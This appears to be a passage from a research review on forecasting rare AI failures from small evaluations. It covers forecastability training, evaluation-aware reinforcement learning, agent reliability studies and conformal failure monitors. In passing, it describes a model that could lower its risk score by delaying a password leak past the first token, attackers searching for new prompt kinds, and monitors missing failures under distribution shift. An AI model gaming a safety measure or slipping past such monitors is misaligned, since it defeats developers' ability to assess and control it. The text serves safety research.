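Replaying conversations before each release, as Williams and colleagues did, gives developers forecasts they can compare with the rates later seen in deployment. When OpenAI compared rates measured on public chats with rates in real use, the best-fit line had a slope of 1.2 and the correlation was 0.65. A correction based on such a line would leave more than half of the variance in the real rates unexplained.

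Direct risk minimisation reduces the danger itself, which is many developers' goal, but it can leave the forecast as wrong as before. Suppose safety training doubles −log p for every input, so that an elicitation probability of 1% becomes 0.01%. Every risk score then falls by log 2, and the tail keeps its shape. In the earlier example, the line forecasts 1.7% for the worst of 100,000 prompts, but the crossword prompts, a kind the evaluation missed, succeed half the time. After the training, the line forecasts 0.03%, and the crossword prompts still succeed 25% of the time.

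| Remedy | Rank error | Curvature error | Missing-kind error | Actual risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Better plotting positions | removes the average | no effect | no effect | unchanged |
| Calibration | removes the average | removes the average | removes the average | unchanged |
| Direct risk minimisation | shrinks if the tail gets less steep | can grow or shrink | shrinks if training includes the kind | falls |
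| Forecastability training | shrinks if the tail gets less steep | usually shrinks | shrinks if training includes the kind | usually falls, given a constraint |

Calibration relies on new evaluations going wrong in the same way as past ones. Forecastability training has a different weakness. It minimises the total error, so it can leave in place errors that cancel each other. For instance, a slight upward bend in the tail can offset the upward bias from rank error. These two effects grow at different rates with R, so even if they cancel at the deployment sizes used in training, they probably won't at much larger ones.

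### Whether the score still measures danger

Training a model against any measure can make that measure less reliable. The password model could have learned to open its reply with a harmless word and give the password afterwards, which would lower the risk score without preventing any leaks.

Schwarzer and Niekum checked for this with the 4B model. They sampled 8,064 continuations of up to 64 tokens from each of three versions of the model and searched the text for the password. The original model leaked it 388 times, 170 of them only after the first token, so the check could detect late leaks. Neither the model trained for forecastability nor the one trained to minimise risk directly leaked it.

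This result suggests that leaks are not common. If the continuations were independent, finding no leaks would exclude leak rates above about one in 2,700, by the rule of three. They were not quite independent, since each prompt supplied four of them. The first-token score implies leak probabilities tens of orders of magnitude smaller, which are too small for sampling to confirm. A search for the password would also miss a reply that spelled it backwards or described it in a riddle.

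In a second audit, the researchers tested whether the training had merely suited one forecasting method. They applied five methods that training had never used, including Gringorten's plotting positions and a generalised Pareto fit. In the harder password game, each method's squared error fell by a factor of between 153 and 632 for the two reported model sizes. All five methods use the same first-token score, so this audit did not test whether that score still tracks danger.

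A developer could go further by keeping some measurements out of training altogether and using them only for the final check.

### Data at deployment scale and attacks nobody foresaw

Schwarzer and Niekum argue that forecastability training is useful when a developer needs many forecasts from small evaluations. The training requires scores for sets of inputs as large as the deployment, and a developer who has those may not need a forecast for that deployment. But a company could, for example, train on a few dozen customers' system prompts with thousands of test inputs each, and then forecast the risk for every new customer from a quick test.

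That answer does not cover the case of a single release to the whole public. In the experiments, the deployment set was 8 to 20 times the size of the evaluation set. A developer who can score a million prompts can train the model so that forecasts from 1,000 prompts to a million are accurate. But a public release needs a forecast from a million to a billion, and the developer has no data that far into the tail to train on. The tail might stay straight beyond the range of the training, but no experiment has tested this.

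Unforeseen kinds of input are a harder problem. The attacks on the held-out passwords came from the same families as in training. When the researchers drew evaluation and deployment prompts from different families, training cut a typical error from a factor of about 5,000 to a factor of about 5. But that training used samples from the deployment families, and Schwarzer and Niekum say the result does not test an unforeseen shift. The optimised prompts also targeted the original model. An attacker would run the search again on the trained model and might find a new kind of prompt that lies far above the straightened line.

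### Training agents that are easy to evaluate

Forecastability training grew out of earlier work on average performance. In *Evaluation-Aware Reinforcement Learning*, Deshmukh, Schwarzer and Niekum (2025) trained agents to do well and also to be easy to assess. Their model is the driving test, in which a few short manoeuvres have to reveal how someone drives in general. The agent acts briefly from a handful of starting points, an evaluator predicts its return from other starting points, and training maximises

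average return − β × average squared prediction error.

The coefficient β sets how much weight training gives to predictability. If the evaluator never changes, raising β can lower the average return but never raise it. To prove this, let f be the average return and g the prediction error, and let policy 1 be the best policy for β₁ and policy 2 the best for a larger β₂.

1. Policy 1 is best for β₁, so f₁ − β₁g₁ ≥ f₂ − β₁g₂.
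2. Policy 2 is best for β₂, so f₂ − β₂g₂ ≥ f₁ − β₂g₁.
3. Adding the two gives (β₂ − β₁)(g₁ − g₂) ≥ 0, so g₂ ≤ g₁. Policy 2 is at least as predictable.
4. Step 1 rearranges to f₁ − f₂ ≥ β₁(g₁ − g₂), which cannot be negative, so policy 2 earns no more than policy 1.

The same argument applies to any fixed forecaster, including a line through ten scores. The argument compares the best possible policies for two values of β, so it is consistent with the gridworld result, where the forecast and the return improved together. The gridworld agent started well short of the best policy, so it could improve on both.

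Deshmukh and colleagues reduced the loss in return by training the evaluator alongside the agent. In three simple video games, agents trained this way earned close to the usual return. For three simulated robots, the table compares this method with ordinary training and the most accurate of three standard estimators.

| Robot task | Prediction error, ordinary training | Prediction error, evaluation-aware | Return relative to ordinary training |
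|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 5.3 | 4.2 | 1.05 |
| Reacher | 35.3 | 13.9 | 1.00 |
| Ant | 15.8 | 16.5 | 1.00 |

It is unclear how much of this gain comes from a more predictable agent and how much from a better evaluator. In a navigation task, most of it seems to have come from the evaluator. The test was in an open field, while the real environment had obstacles. With the best standard estimator, the error was 2.11 for the ordinary agent and 1.97 for the evaluation-aware agent. It fell to 1.65 when the evaluation-aware agent was used with its own evaluator.

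None of this concerns rare failures. The evaluator's error is an average over starting points, so it could be small even if the evaluator were badly wrong about one starting point in 100,000.

### Predictability as a design aim

Some researchers would put predictability ahead of performance. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* (2023) illustrates this with six imaginary self-driving systems that each score 62.5% on average. One does badly on winding roads and another in fog, while two others fail in no simple pattern. Passengers can work around the first system's weakness by avoiding winding roads. The paper defines a system's unpredictability as the lowest average error that any predictor can achieve with a given amount of resources, and proposes using a system only under the conditions where it is predictably reliable.

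By that definition, a system that always fails is perfectly predictable. The paper acknowledges this and concludes that developers have to weigh predictability against how well the system works. The models that answered with asterisks and the unmasked run in which the leak probability rose above 0.5 both show that the problem can arise in practice. A developer who reports an accurate forecast should therefore also report the forecast risk and how well the model still does its ordinary work.

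Tests of AI agents suggest that better models are not automatically more predictable. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on general assistant tasks and simulated customer service. Over 24 months of releases, accuracy improved much more than reliability. The researchers also had each agent rate its confidence after finishing a task. Recent models' ratings matched their overall success rates better than older models' ratings did. On the assistant tasks, however, the ratings had not become noticeably better at distinguishing successes from failures, and those of some of the newest models had become worse.

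Rabanser and colleagues recommend designing agents for reliability from the start, but they measured existing models and did not train any. Their customer-service test has 26 tasks, each run five times under normal conditions, which is far too few runs to estimate how often rare disasters happen. They leave safety out of their overall reliability score because an average would hide an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe the other 1%. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) also describes the severity of agents' failures as heavy-tailed. Rabanser and colleagues warn that developers can game reliability scores, and that an agent can be consistent and well calibrated while pursuing the wrong goal.

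Another approach leaves the agent unchanged and trains a separate monitor to raise the alarm before the agent fails. Katz, Braimah and colleagues, in *Conformal Preemption of Failures in Sequential Decision-Making Agents*, built such a monitor and tested it on simulated walking robots and on drones avoiding obstacles. It comes with a statistical guarantee for any agent, and in small problems its rate of false alarms was close to the best achievable. Unlike a forecast, such a monitor can stop a particular failure. But the guarantee holds only if the episodes used to calibrate the monitor are exchangeable with those it meets later, meaning that their order carries no information. When Katz and colleagues broke that condition in simulation, the share of failures the monitor missed rose fairly gradually, though a new kind of attack could make it rise much more sharply.
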